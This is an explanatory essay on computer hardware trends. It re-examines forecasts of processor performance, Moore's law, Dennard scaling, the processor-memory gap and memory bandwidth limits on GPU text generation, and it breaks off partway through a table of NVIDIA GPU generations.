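Gwennap's article in the industry newsletter *Microprocessor Report* extended such lines to 2000, so its projections can be compared with what happened. It charted x86 chips from 1979 and RISC chips from 1986. The leading RISC chips had improved about 55% a year, and x86 chips had reached a rate of 50%. At those rates, the fastest RISC chip of 2000 would score 3,000 on SPEC's 1992 integer suite and the fastest x86 chip 1,200. If designers ran out of ideas and only the technology improved, the scores would be 1,800 and 900.

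The machine that Hennessy and Patterson plot for 2000 has an Intel Pentium III, an x86 chip, and scores 1,779. That is 48% above Gwennap's optimistic projection for x86 and almost exactly the pessimistic projection for RISC. The textbook's scale isn't identical to the 1992 suite's, so the multiples are also worth comparing. Gwennap expected the best RISC chip to improve tenfold from early 1995. In the textbook data, the top score rose 6.4-fold from the 300-MHz Alpha of 1995 to the Pentium III of 2000.

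The RISC projection looks better when judged by date. IBM's Power4, a RISC processor, scored 3,016 in 2001, only a year later than projected. When performance grows by around 50% a year, a forecast that is only a year off can still be far too high for a given date. The worse error was to assume that RISC and x86 would keep improving at the same rate, with RISC about twice as fast. Hardenbergh's calculations from the year before had already shown cheap machines gaining on expensive ones.

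### The forecast that performance would not double before 2038

The sixth edition came out in late 2017, though its copyright date is 2019. The caption of its chart ends with improvement of "just 3.5% per year, or doubling every 20 years!" Patterson and three colleagues reproduced the chart in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018), an article about Google's TPU, a chip built for neural networks. They labeled the last segment "End of the Line" and wrote that at the current rate, performance on standard processor benchmarks would not double before 2038. Their label gives the rate as 3%, which would mean doubling in 23 years, but the 2038 date fits 3.5%.

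A rate for "since 2015" in a book from 2017 can rest on only about two years of data. The seventh edition's chart shows how fragile such a rate is. Its last two points from the 2006 suite are 49,935 and 53,612, an increase of 7.4%. If they are two years apart, growth was

(53,612 ÷ 49,935)^(1/2) − 1 = 3.6% a year.

That is close enough to 3.5% to suggest that Hennessy and Patterson made a similar calculation. But the same processor can score differently in different companies' servers. If the second of these two scores had been 9% higher, the rate would have been 8.2% and the doubling time under nine years. Hennessy and Patterson also knew that a new suite would be added to the chart, because they noted that the 2017 suite had too few results to plot.

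Those results exceeded the forecast. The seventh edition's five points from the 2017 suite rise by 49% from lowest to highest in roughly four years, whereas growth of 3% to 3.5% a year would have produced a rise of 13% to 15%. All five scores come from one suite, so an error in a linking factor can't explain the rise. By about 2022, performance was 57% of the way to doubling on a logarithmic scale. If growth continued at 9% a year, performance doubled around 2025, about 13 years earlier than forecast.

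The forecast by Jouppi and colleagues was about standard benchmarks, and it was much too pessimistic about them. It could be defended on the grounds that a single core did not speed up as much as the benchmark scores rose. The last machines from the 2006 suite had four cores and the newest ones have eight, so automatic parallelization had more cores to use. Maximum clock rates rose only from 4.5 to 5.1 GHz, or 13%. Jouppi and colleagues may have had single cores in mind, since they described their chart as showing the performance of processor cores.

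Another analysis supports the faster rate. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 integer results from the 2017 suite, dated 2017 to 2024. The fitted scores rise by about 0.003 points a day, or 1.1 points a year. Because this yearly increase is fixed, the percentage growth falls as scores rise, from 12% a year at a score of 9 to 7% at a score of 15, both well above 3.5%.

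The same analysis includes a check on the link between the 2006 and 2017 suites. A fit to 780 computers that ran both gives

2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94.

This predicts 8.94 for a 2006 score of 77.4, which is the textbook's 49,935 point. Dividing 77.4 by 8.66, the linking factor implied by the textbook's chart, also gives 8.94. This agreement confirms the link at the start of the final segment, so the 9% rate looks sound.

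The analysis suggests that the growth came mainly from memory. Across the machines tested, differences in memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver per second) could change scores by a factor of two, while differences in clock rate could change them by only about 22%. But newer computers tend to have faster memory, and the formula doesn't include the date, so some of the effect credited to memory may come from other improvements made at the same time.

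Experts had underestimated recent growth before. Preshing began the 2012 recount after seeing two pessimistic assessments of single-threaded performance. Bill Dally of NVIDIA had put recent growth at about 5% a year, and a graph from Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that performance was falling. The SPEC results showed growth of 21% a year.

### Did the case for specialized chips need the forecast?

Jouppi and colleagues used the flat end of the line to argue that only specialized chips, which do a few tasks extremely well, could still bring major improvements. They measured the TPU on six neural-network programs representing 95% of its workload in Google's data centers and found it 29 times as fast as a contemporary general-purpose processor, a result that doesn't depend on the line.

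A general-purpose processor would take 8 years to become 29 times as fast at 52% annual growth, 39 years at 9%, and 98 years at 3.5% (ln 29 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)). The end of 52% growth strengthened the case for specialized chips, because buyers in the 1990s had been able to get much of the gain by waiting for the next few generations of ordinary processors. The difference between 9% and 3.5% does not matter to anyone choosing hardware, because both waits are too long.

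Google started the TPU project in 2013, after a projection that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing demand on its data centers. The goal was to improve performance per dollar tenfold. General-purpose processors were then improving by a little under 12% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes more than 20 years. The TPU was running in Google's data centers 15 months after engineers started work on it, well before anyone published the 3.5% rate.

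In the sixth edition, Hennessy and Patterson wrote that specialization was the only path left to improve energy, performance and cost. When the growth rate changed in the seventh edition, they kept this conclusion but added the word "significantly" to "improve". The original claim was too strong, since ordinary processors kept improving by 9% a year.

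## Why the line bent: transistors, clock rate, power and cores

The textbook chart has a single line, so it shows when processor performance slowed but not why. Another well-known chart has five lines covering the same years: the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), single-thread performance, clock rate, power and the number of processor cores. In the mid-2000s, clock rate and power levelled off and performance grew more slowly. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers began putting several cores on a chip.

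### The chart with five lines

Mark Horowitz and five colleagues compiled the original data, which ended in 2010. C. Moore, probably the Chuck Moore of AMD whose pessimistic graph Preshing disputed, added trend lines and extended them speculatively into the future. Karl Rupp, a computational scientist, took over the chart in 2015. He recovered the older points from the published picture with digitizing software and added newer chips from Intel, AMD and IBM. *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020) covers 1971 to 2019, and the version used in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) runs to 2021.

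Each line has its own unit, so only the slopes and bends matter, not where the lines cross. The lines also describe somewhat different sets of chips. Geerolf, in *Microprocessor Trend Data*, counted 102 points each for clock rate and power, 100 for transistors, 91 for cores and 76 for performance. Our World in Data keeps the highest transistor count of each year, whereas the textbook picks machines by speed. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, noted in 2018 that Intel no longer released transistor counts, so the recent part of the transistor line depends on other companies' counts.

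### Moore's law

The transistor line is the oldest of the five. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. That number was then about 50, because with fewer components each one carried more of the cost of the silicon and the package, and with more, too many chips were defective. The original measure was therefore economic and had little to do with the largest chip anyone could make.

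EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the plot's five points as products of Fairchild Semiconductor, where Gordon Moore ran research: a single transistor from 1959, then circuits with 7, 18, 34 and 58 components from about 1962 to 1965. A line fitted to the logarithms of those counts gives 0.998 doublings a year, or 1.007 without the transistor, which wasn't a circuit. Moore extended the line ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975, almost exactly 16 doublings from the 1959 transistor.

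The forecast held up well. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then asked where the growth had come from:

65,000 ≈ 20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer circuits).

Moore thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, and expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Larger chips and finer lines alone had multiplied the count by 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years, so growth without further gains from cleverness would slow by about as much as he expected.

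This second forecast lasted much longer than the first. Voronoi's *Moore's Law has held true for more than half a century* uses Rupp's data to calculate a doubling time of 2.03 years, from 2,308 transistors in 1971 to 58.2 million in 2021. The last figure should be 58.2 billion, because 58.2 million would give a doubling time of 3.4 years.

### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors once brought higher clock rates without making chips hotter. The explanation starts with dynamic power, the power a chip uses to switch its transistors on and off:

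dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Capacitance is the charge a circuit must move for each volt, and frequency is how often it switches. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and reduce its voltage by the same factor. The middle column below applies their rules to a transistor half as long and half as wide, and the last column shows the same smaller transistor at the original voltage.

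| | Voltage also halves | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ½ | ½ |
| Voltage² | ¼ | 1 |
| Frequency | 2 | 2 |
| Power per transistor | ¼ | 1 |
| Transistors in the same area | 4 | 4 |
| Power in the same area | 1 | 4 |

Under the original rules, halving the transistors' dimensions lets a chip of the same size hold four times as many, run twice as fast and use no more power. Dennard and colleagues built transistors at one-fifth the usual scale, and the current and the switching voltage fell about as predicted.

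They also found an exception that became important thirty years later. A transistor leaks a little current when it is off, and this behaviour doesn't scale. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explained that to stay fast at a lower supply voltage, a transistor must also turn on at a lower voltage, and that leakage rises exponentially as this threshold falls. By the early 2000s, leakage used so much power that designers could no longer keep lowering the threshold. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) concluded that for the next generation of fast chips, cutting the supply voltage further would increase total power at a given speed.

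The industry had never followed the 1974 rules closely. Horowitz and colleagues show that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, while clock rates rose rapidly. Chipmakers coped by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor, and by letting chips run hotter. According to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, early 32-bit processors such as Intel's 80386 used about 2 watts, while a recent Xeon uses 270.

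From the mid-1990s, falling voltage reduced the energy of each switch. In the trend that Horowitz and colleagues fitted, voltage dropped from 5 volts to about 1.3, which alone cuts that energy about 15-fold. Modern processors run at just under 1 volt, so the saving since then is less than twofold. By the time voltage stopped falling, chips were also close to the limit of what air could cool, and designers had no easy way left to offset the extra power that faster clocks needed.

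### What happened to clock rates

Hennessy and colleagues plot the clock rates of the machines on their performance chart. The rate rose by less than 15% a year from 1978 to 1986 and by almost 40% a year from then until 2003, and has been flat since. In 2008 Intel started offering Turbo mode, which lets a chip exceed its normal rate in short bursts until it gets too warm. The turbo rate grew by about 2% a year from 2011 to 2022, according to the textbook.

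Most of this agrees with the chart's labels. The early figure is correct only if the 16.7-MHz Sun-4 dates from 1987, as on the performance chart, rather than 1986, as on its label. Growth from 5 MHz in 1978 is 14.3% a year with the 1987 date and 16.3% with the 1986 date. The turbo figure looks slightly low, since an increase from 3.6 GHz in 2010 to 5.1 GHz in 2022 is 2.9% a year.

Between 1986 and 2003, performance grew 52% a year, mostly because clock rates grew 40% a year. Everything else contributed only about 9% a year (1.52 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.09). After 2003, most of the growth came from sources other than clock rate. The Xeon plotted for 2003 and the newest Xeon on the chart both have a normal clock rate of 3.2 GHz, but the newer one scores 14.7 times as high. Turbo mode accounts for at most a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of at least 9 came from more work per clock tick, more cores,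 better memory and better compilers.

### More cores, and Amdahl's law

In 2004 Intel cancelled its fast single-core projects and, like its competitors, turned to putting several processors on each chip. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* explains the choice with round numbers. In the earlier period, each doubling of transistors came with 2.8 times as many switching events per unit of energy, so twice as many transistors could run at 1.4 times the clock rate (2.8 ÷ 2) for the same power. The extra transistors also raised the work done per clock cycle 1.4-fold, so performance doubled. Later, energy efficiency only doubled with each doubling of transistors, so the clock rate could not rise without using more power. Using the extra transistors to build a bigger core would have made it 1.4 times as fast, while using them for a second core could double the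 work done.

Slower cores are also more efficient. In an example from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, reducing voltage and frequency by 15% each cuts dynamic power to 0.85³, or 61%, of its original value. Two such cores use 1.23 times the power of the original core and can do 1.7 times the work. In a 2006 paper, Dennard and colleagues similarly proposed lowering the voltage modestly over two generations, which would let a chipmaker fit four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, without using more power.

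The catch is that a program must have enough work to divide. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up on n cores when a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n).

Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of a program is sequential, 8 cores make it 4.7 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast. Going from 8 cores to 64 therefore less than doubles the speed, and no number of cores can make the program more than 10 times as fast. The law doesn't apply in the same way to a data center with thousands of separate requests to serve, which is one reason server chips have many more cores than the machines on the textbook chart.

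Power also limits the number of active cores. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, described a 24-core Intel chip that ran at 2.2 GHz within 165 watts. A single core could reach 3.4 GHz, but running all 24 at that speed would take 255 watts. That estimate is low because it assumes the voltage wouldn't have to rise with the clock. For a future 64-core chip that needed 250 watts, Hennessy calculated that a 180-watt limit would allow only 46 cores to run at once, leaving the rest as what engineers call "dark silicon".

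In 2015 Rupp predicted that the number of cores would grow in proportion to the number of transistors, with no significant change in clock rate or power. This was roughly right for clock rate, but power has risen in the largest chips. Hennessy and colleagues mention recent ones from Intel and NVIDIA that approach 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling.

### Did Moore's law fail by 2022?

Hennessy and colleagues write that Moore's prediction held for about 50 years but no longer does. They support this with one comparison. The newest Intel processor in the 2010 edition had 1.17 billion transistors. At Moore's rate, they write, a 2022 processor should have had 105.9 billion, but Apple's M2 had 20 billion, about a fifth as many.

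The expected number is too high. Dividing 105.9 by 1.17 gives 90.5, which is 6.5 doublings, or 13 years of growth at two years each. From 2010 to 2022 is 12 years, and

1.17 billion × 2^(12/2) = 74.9 billion.

The M2 still falls well short of that, at 27%, but it is a chip for laptops and tablets, and larger chips came out in the same year. NVIDIA reports 80 billion transistors for its H100, an AI accelerator, and Apple reports 114 billion for the M1 Ultra, a desktop processor that joins two identical pieces of silicon, or dies.

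| Chip (2022) | Transistors | Share of 105.9 billion | Share of 74.9 billion | Doubling time since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 | 20 billion | 19% | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Apple M1 Ultra, one die | 57 billion | 54% | 76% | 2.1 years |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 billion | 76% | 107% | 2.0 years |
| Apple M1 Ultra, both dies | 114 billion | 108% | 152% | 1.8 years |

Depending on the chip, transistor counts either fell far short of Moore's law or exceeded it. The M1 Ultra's full count is the weakest evidence for the law, because the chip joins two dies and the law concerns components on one integrated circuit. In 1965 Moore treated joining separately packaged circuits as an alternative to building bigger ones.

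A fairer test accounts for chip size, because a chip can gain transistors just by being larger. In the textbook's table of milestones, the transistor count for Intel's Core i7 rose only 50% between 2010 and 2015, to 1.75 billion. But the chip's area fell from 240 to 122 square millimetres, so the number of transistors per square millimetre nearly tripled.

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, 3.4 times that of the 2010 processor. Its 68-fold gain in transistors therefore combines a 3.4-fold gain in area with a 20-fold gain in density. Density grew about 28% a year, compared with the historical rate of 35% that Hennessy and colleagues give. The comparison is rough because graphics chips and general-purpose processors have different layouts, but it suggests a moderate slowdown. The textbook is probably right that Moore's law was slowing, but the slowdown was much smaller than the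 factor of five implies.

Testing the law as Moore first stated it would require the manufacturing cost per transistor, which none of these counts measures. Intel's *Press Kit* still includes a "minimal rise in cost" in its definition of the law. Hennessy's slides indicate that progress in cost per transistor was slowing faster than growth in the counts, because factories had become so expensive. The case for a slowdown is therefore stronger when the definition includes cost.

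### What the five lines can show about cause

Before 2003, transistor counts, clock rate, power and performance all rose, which is weak evidence about which caused which. Any two quantities that grow steadily for decades will correlate closely, whether or not either affects the other.

Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years after 2003, so a shortage of transistors can't explain why performance growth slowed then. Moore's law outlived Dennard scaling by at least a decade. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. That would be true if every transistor had kept switching at ever higher rates, but chipmakers held clock rates down and left parts of their chips idle.

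The chart doesn't show whether power held back clock rates. Power depends on frequency, so the power line would have flattened even if designers had stopped raising clock rates for some other reason. The evidence that power was the cause comes from the physics of leakage and from what engineers reported at the time. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), which plots performance, clock rate and power separately, names power as the principal reason that clock rates stalled. The five-line chart would be more useful here if it included supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues plotted voltage, and its decline slowed at the chip generation of the early 2000s, or one generation sooner in the fastest processors, which fits the explanation that power was the limit.

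Hennessy and colleagues blame the 2003 slowdown on both power and the limited number of instructions a processor can usefully run at once. The chart has no line for the second cause, and its five lines don't show how much each cause contributed. Processors had gained speed by working on many instructions at once, which requires guessing which way a program will go at each branch. In Hennessy's example, a processor has 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. Even if it guesses each branch correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 15 right is 0.99^15, or 86%, and each wrong guess wastes energy on work the processor must throw away. Longer pipelines would have allowed faster clocks but put still more instructions at risk.

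## Processor speed against memory speed

The five-line chart leaves out memory. A processor can calculate only with data it has received, and most of that data is stored in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the separate chips that make up a computer's main memory. Memory speed can mean latency, the delay between a request and the arrival of the data, or bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. Both have improved more slowly than processors, but by very different amounts, so the size of the gap on a chart depends on which one it uses.

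### The processor-memory gap chart

The best-known version of this chart is in *Memory Hierarchy Design* (2026), the second chapter of the textbook's seventh edition. Two lines start together in 1980 and diverge on a logarithmic scale. The upper line shows how many memory requests a single processor core makes per second. The lower line shows how many accesses per second DRAM could complete if it handled them one at a time. This rate is 1 divided by the latency.

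The caption gives assumed growth rates. Processor requests grow 25% a year until 1986, 52% until 2000 and 20% until 2005, with only small gains in the next decade. Memory improves 7% a year until 2015 and hardly at all afterwards. By 2005 the processor line has therefore risen by

1.25^6 × 1.52^14 × 1.20^5 ≈ 3,300

and the memory line by 1.07^25, or 5.4. The gap is about 600-fold. After that, it can have kept growing only if a single core's requests rose by more than 7% a year.

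The memory line may overstate how much latency improved. A table in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* lists memory-module latency as 225 nanoseconds in 1980, 52 in 2000 and 48 in 2016. That is a 4.7-fold improvement, while the line's 7% a year until 2015 would give 10.7-fold. The two chapters may define an access differently, but the table shows that latency barely improved after 2000.

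Other versions of the chart use other rates. One from Patterson and Hennessy's companion textbook, reproduced in the course notes *Memory*, has two processor lines, a slow one rising 25% a year after 1985 and a fast one rising 40%, against 9% for DRAM. A widely copied slide, *Where Does the Performance Go?*, has processors improving 60% a year, DRAM improving 9%, and the gap between them growing 50%. At those rates, the gap should grow 47% a year (1.60 ÷ 1.09 = 1.47). A DRAM rate of 7% would fit both the 50% figure and the ten-year doubling time that the slide gives for DRAM.

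### A rate compared with a delay

The processor line is a rate of requests, while the memory line comes from the delay of a single request. Comparing them would be fair if memory finished each request before starting the next, but modern memory works on many requests at once.

Multiplying bandwidth by latency gives the amount of data in transit at any moment. In the same table of milestones, a 1980 module delivered 13 megabytes a second with a delay of 225 nanoseconds, so about 3 bytes were in transit. In 2021 the figures were 51,000 megabytes a second and 46 nanoseconds, or about 2,350 bytes. If each request fetches 64 bytes, that is 37 requests in progress at once. Delay and rate were nearly interchangeable in 1980, but a chart that treats them as interchangeable in 2021 understates the rate at which memory can deliver data by a factor of 37.

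Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, gives separate growth rates for both. Processor bandwidth, meaning instructions completed per second, grew 50% a year and DRAM bandwidth 27%. Processor latency improved 17% a year and DRAM latency 7%. The size of the gap depends on which rates are paired:

| Comparison | Growth of the gap per year | Gap after 20 years |
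|---|---|---|
| Processor bandwidth against memory latency | 40% | 860-fold |
| Processor bandwidth against memory bandwidth | 18% | 28-fold |
| Processor latency against memory latency | 9% | 6-fold |

The textbook chart is closest to the first row. There was a gap on every measure, but it was much smaller when both lines measured the same thing. Latency matters most to programs that must wait for one request to return before making the next, for example when each record in a list contains the address of the next.

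Shalf (2007) used the gap chart in a talk about whether memory bandwidth would hold back multicore chips. The chart is weak evidence for that worry because it doesn't show bandwidth, but the worry was reasonable because more cores make more requests. *Memory Hierarchy Design* compares the peak demand of an eight-core Intel i9 with what its main memory can supply. The chapter's demand figure of 3,840 gigabytes a second includes 192 billion data requests a second. Eight cores making four requests per clock cycle at 3 GHz would make only 96 billion, which reduces the total to about 2,300 gigabytes a second. Main memory can supply between 2% and 3% of that, so caches have to supply the rest.

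### The memory wall

The most famous argument from diverging lines is a short note, Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*. It starts from the average time a processor waits for data:

average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time,

where p is the share of requests that the cache can answer. Wulf and McKee assumed that a cache access takes one processor cycle and always will, because caches speed up with processors. They also assumed a perfect cache, which misses only when a program asks for something for the first time. No improvement to the cache could remove those first-time misses, which they put at 1% of requests.

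About one instruction in five uses memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, the processor spends all its time waiting and a faster one would not help. That is the wall. Wulf and McKee started with DRAM four times slower than cache and let processors improve 80% a year and DRAM 7%. For 2005 this gives

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 × (1.80 ÷ 1.07)^10 = 8.25 cycles.

Their figure for 2000 was 1.52 cycles and for 2010 it was 98.8. On these assumptions the average passes five cycles in late 2003.

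Growth in the textbook's performance line slowed in 2003, mainly because of power limits rather than memory speed. The 80% rate was also too high. With the textbook's growth rates for processors, and its 7% rate for DRAM until 2015, the same formula puts the memory wall at about 2021.

Anton Ertl's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* raises a more basic objection to the fixed 1% miss rate. The number of first-time misses depends on how much memory a program uses, not on how long it runs, so a program that works on the same data for an hour has a far lower miss rate than one that stops after a second. The total time these misses take is roughly the memory used divided by the bandwidth. Reading 16 gigabytes once at 51 gigabytes a second takes about a third of a second, however fast the processor is. Caches can also fetch more data per miss. Intel's 486 fetched 16 bytes at a time and the Pentium 4's second-level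 cache fetched 128, so a program reading through memory in order would miss one-eighth as often on the Pentium 4.

Designers also added more levels of cache. Suppose a small cache answers in 1 nanosecond, 5% of requests miss it, and memory takes 80 nanoseconds. The average wait is 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 5 nanoseconds. A second cache that takes 5 nanoseconds and catches four-fifths of those misses cuts the average to

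1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.2 × 80) = 2.05 nanoseconds.

Caches took up chip area. In Patterson's example, Intel's Itanium 2 used about 85% of its 211 million transistors for caches. High-end processors now have 60 megabytes of cache or more.

Wulf and McKee noted that every earlier forecast of an end to performance growth had failed because of an unstated assumption, and wrote that theirs was "probably wrong too". It was wrong as a forecast for all programs, but Ertl accepts the weaker claim that memory limits some programs and can come to limit others as processors speed up.

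### Latency against bandwidth

Patterson's own chart plots improvement in latency horizontally and improvement in bandwidth vertically, with no time axis. Both scales are logarithmic and show improvement relative to an early product. Processors, memory, networks and disks each have a path through successive products. All four paths rise well above the diagonal line that marks equal improvement.

| | Bandwidth gain, Patterson (2004) | Latency gain, Patterson (2004) | Bandwidth gain, seventh edition | Latency gain, seventh edition |
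|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2,250 | 21 | 44,800 | 64 |
| Network | 1,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 50 |
| Memory | 120 | 4 | 3,900 | 5 |
| Disk | 143 | 8 | 475 | 4 |

Patterson derived a rule of thumb from the original data that latency improves by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at most in the time bandwidth takes to double. Since 1.4² is about 2, bandwidth improves by at least the square of the improvement in latency. Hennessy and colleagues listed this among the rules of thumb in their fourth edition, and the newer figures still satisfy it.

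Patterson's explanation for why bandwidth has improved more than latency begins with Moore's law. Extra transistors and connections can move more data in parallel, but they don't make any one item arrive sooner, and signals have farther to travel on larger chips. Distance also sets a minimum delay for networks. Some techniques increase bandwidth but worsen latency, such as queues, which keep equipment busy by making requests wait. Patterson adds that higher bandwidth is easier to sell than lower latency.

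*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* gives the gains in its updated chart's caption as about 450 to 80,000 times for bandwidth and 5 to 64 times for latency. The lower figure for latency should be 4, because the first disk in the table took 48.3 milliseconds and the newest takes 12. The newest disk responds more slowly than its predecessor because it is a different model, with far more capacity, that spins at half the speed. Processor latency also appears to get worse between 2015 and 2021, but only because the chart uses normal clock rates. At turbo rates, the time for a 14-cycle operation fell from 3.3 nanoseconds to 2.7.

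Without a time axis, the chart is less sensitive to release dates, but readers can't get a growth rate from it. The network path ends with a standard that was not due for completion until 2026.

### The same comparison for AI chips

For AI chips the usual comparison is between peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth. Both are rates, so the mismatch in the textbook chart doesn't arise. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs grew 62.3% a year from 2007 to 2025 and their memory bandwidth 22.6%. Dividing the growth factors gives

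1.623 ÷ 1.226 = 1.324,

so the operations available per byte of data moved grew about 32% a year, doubling every two and a half years.

Bandwidth would have grown more slowly without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips beside the processor and connects them with many more wires. NVIDIA adopted HBM in 2016, when the highest bandwidth among its GPUs rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. Among GPUs with HBM, bandwidth has grown 26.8% a year.

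The gap between processor and memory speed also depends on numerical precision. Operations per byte grew 23.5% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, and 10.6% a year for 64-bit arithmetic on the GPUs best equipped for it. The gap grew fastest in low-precision arithmetic, which NVIDIA prioritized for AI.

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) had found a similar divergence over a longer period. Over 20 years, the peak performance of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold. Performance grew 3.0-fold every two years and DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold, which implies that operations per byte grew 37% a year. Some of that growth probably comes from changes in number format, because they attribute a more than tenfold gain in performance to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

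### How many operations per byte?

Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth gives its balance point, the number of operations a program must perform on each byte it fetches to reach the peak. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the general formula, known as the roofline model:

highest possible FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

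The specifications below come mainly from *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024). The P100 figures are from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the H100 figures are from *TileMaxSim* (2026).

| GPU | Dense 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 19 | 0.73 | 26 |
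| V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

The balance point rose fivefold between the P100 of 2016 and the V100 of 2017, the first NVIDIA GPU with Tensor Cores. From the V100 to the B200 of 2024 it only doubled, growing about 11% a year. The 32% trend is therefore a poor guide to recent chips. NVIDIA also lowered the balance point with the H200, which has the same peak processing speed as the H100 but faster memory. The balance point also varies between versions of the same chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 for another version of the H100.

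### Generating text one token at a time

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU must read essentially all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the GPU uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. That is far below the balance point of every chip in the table, so all of them can easily manage the arithmetic.

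Take Llama 2 7B, an older model with 6.7 billion weights, which occupy 13.4 gigabytes. Ignoring everything except the weights, each token requires:

| | V100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 14.9 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic at peak | 0.11 ms | 0.006 ms |
| Most tokens per second | 67 | about 600 |
| Share of peak FLOP/s used | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The B200 has 18 times the peak performance of the V100 but generates text at most 9 times as fast, because it has only 9 times the memory bandwidth. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 could make generation up to four times as fast on either chip, without faster arithmetic.

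Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel processor. They compared GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes all its tokens together. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

Companies that serve many users can reduce the problem by generating text for all of them together, so that the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every user. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that the number of operations per byte of weights equals the number of texts in progress. A V100 would need 139 texts at once to reach its balance point, and a B200, which *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calls a current flagship, would need 281.

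But each text also has its own cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the GPU must reread that cache for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for 4,000 tokens takes up 2.1 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B. For 281 texts, that is 590 gigabytes, three times the B200's memory. The newer Llama 3 8B needs only 0.54 gigabytes per text, so 281 texts would fit. Reading the weights and caches would still take about 21 milliseconds per step, compared with roughly 2 for the arithmetic.

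When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens in parallel and use each weight many times per fetch from memory. Training has the same advantage, so peak FLOP/s is a better guide to the speed of both than to that of generating text.

The balance point gives only an upper limit on speed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports a 32-bit test on batches of 32 texts, in which NVIDIA's L40S ran most of a small model's layers faster than the H100 did, despite having less than half the bandwidth. Most layers were too small to keep all of the H100's arithmetic units busy, and the H100 was faster on the one layer that was large enough.

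## What NVIDIA's and Google's charts of their own chips show

NVIDIA's best-known chart shows the speed of a single GPU rising about 1,000-fold in eight years, a trend people call Huang's law after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Google's engineers report that the speed of their largest AI supercomputer rose 3,600-fold, also in eight years. Both figures follow from the makers' specifications, but both compare speeds measured in different number formats, and Google's also compares machines of very different sizes. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic throughout, single-chip speed rose about 130-fold on NVIDIA's chart and 50-fold in Google's data.

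### NVIDIA's thousandfold chart

The 2024 version of the chart, from Wright's company slides *NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory* (2024), has one point for each of five GPU generations. The last two columns below convert the points to dense 16-bit arithmetic by halving each rate once if it assumes sparsity and once for each halving of precision below 16 bits.

| Generation | Plotted TFLOP/s | Format | Gain over previous | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | Gain over previous |
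|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal (2016) | 19 | 16-bit | | 19 | |
| Volta (2017) | 130 | 16-bit | 6.8 | 130 | 6.8 |
| Ampere (2020) | 620 | 16-bit, sparse | 4.8 | 310 | 2.4 |
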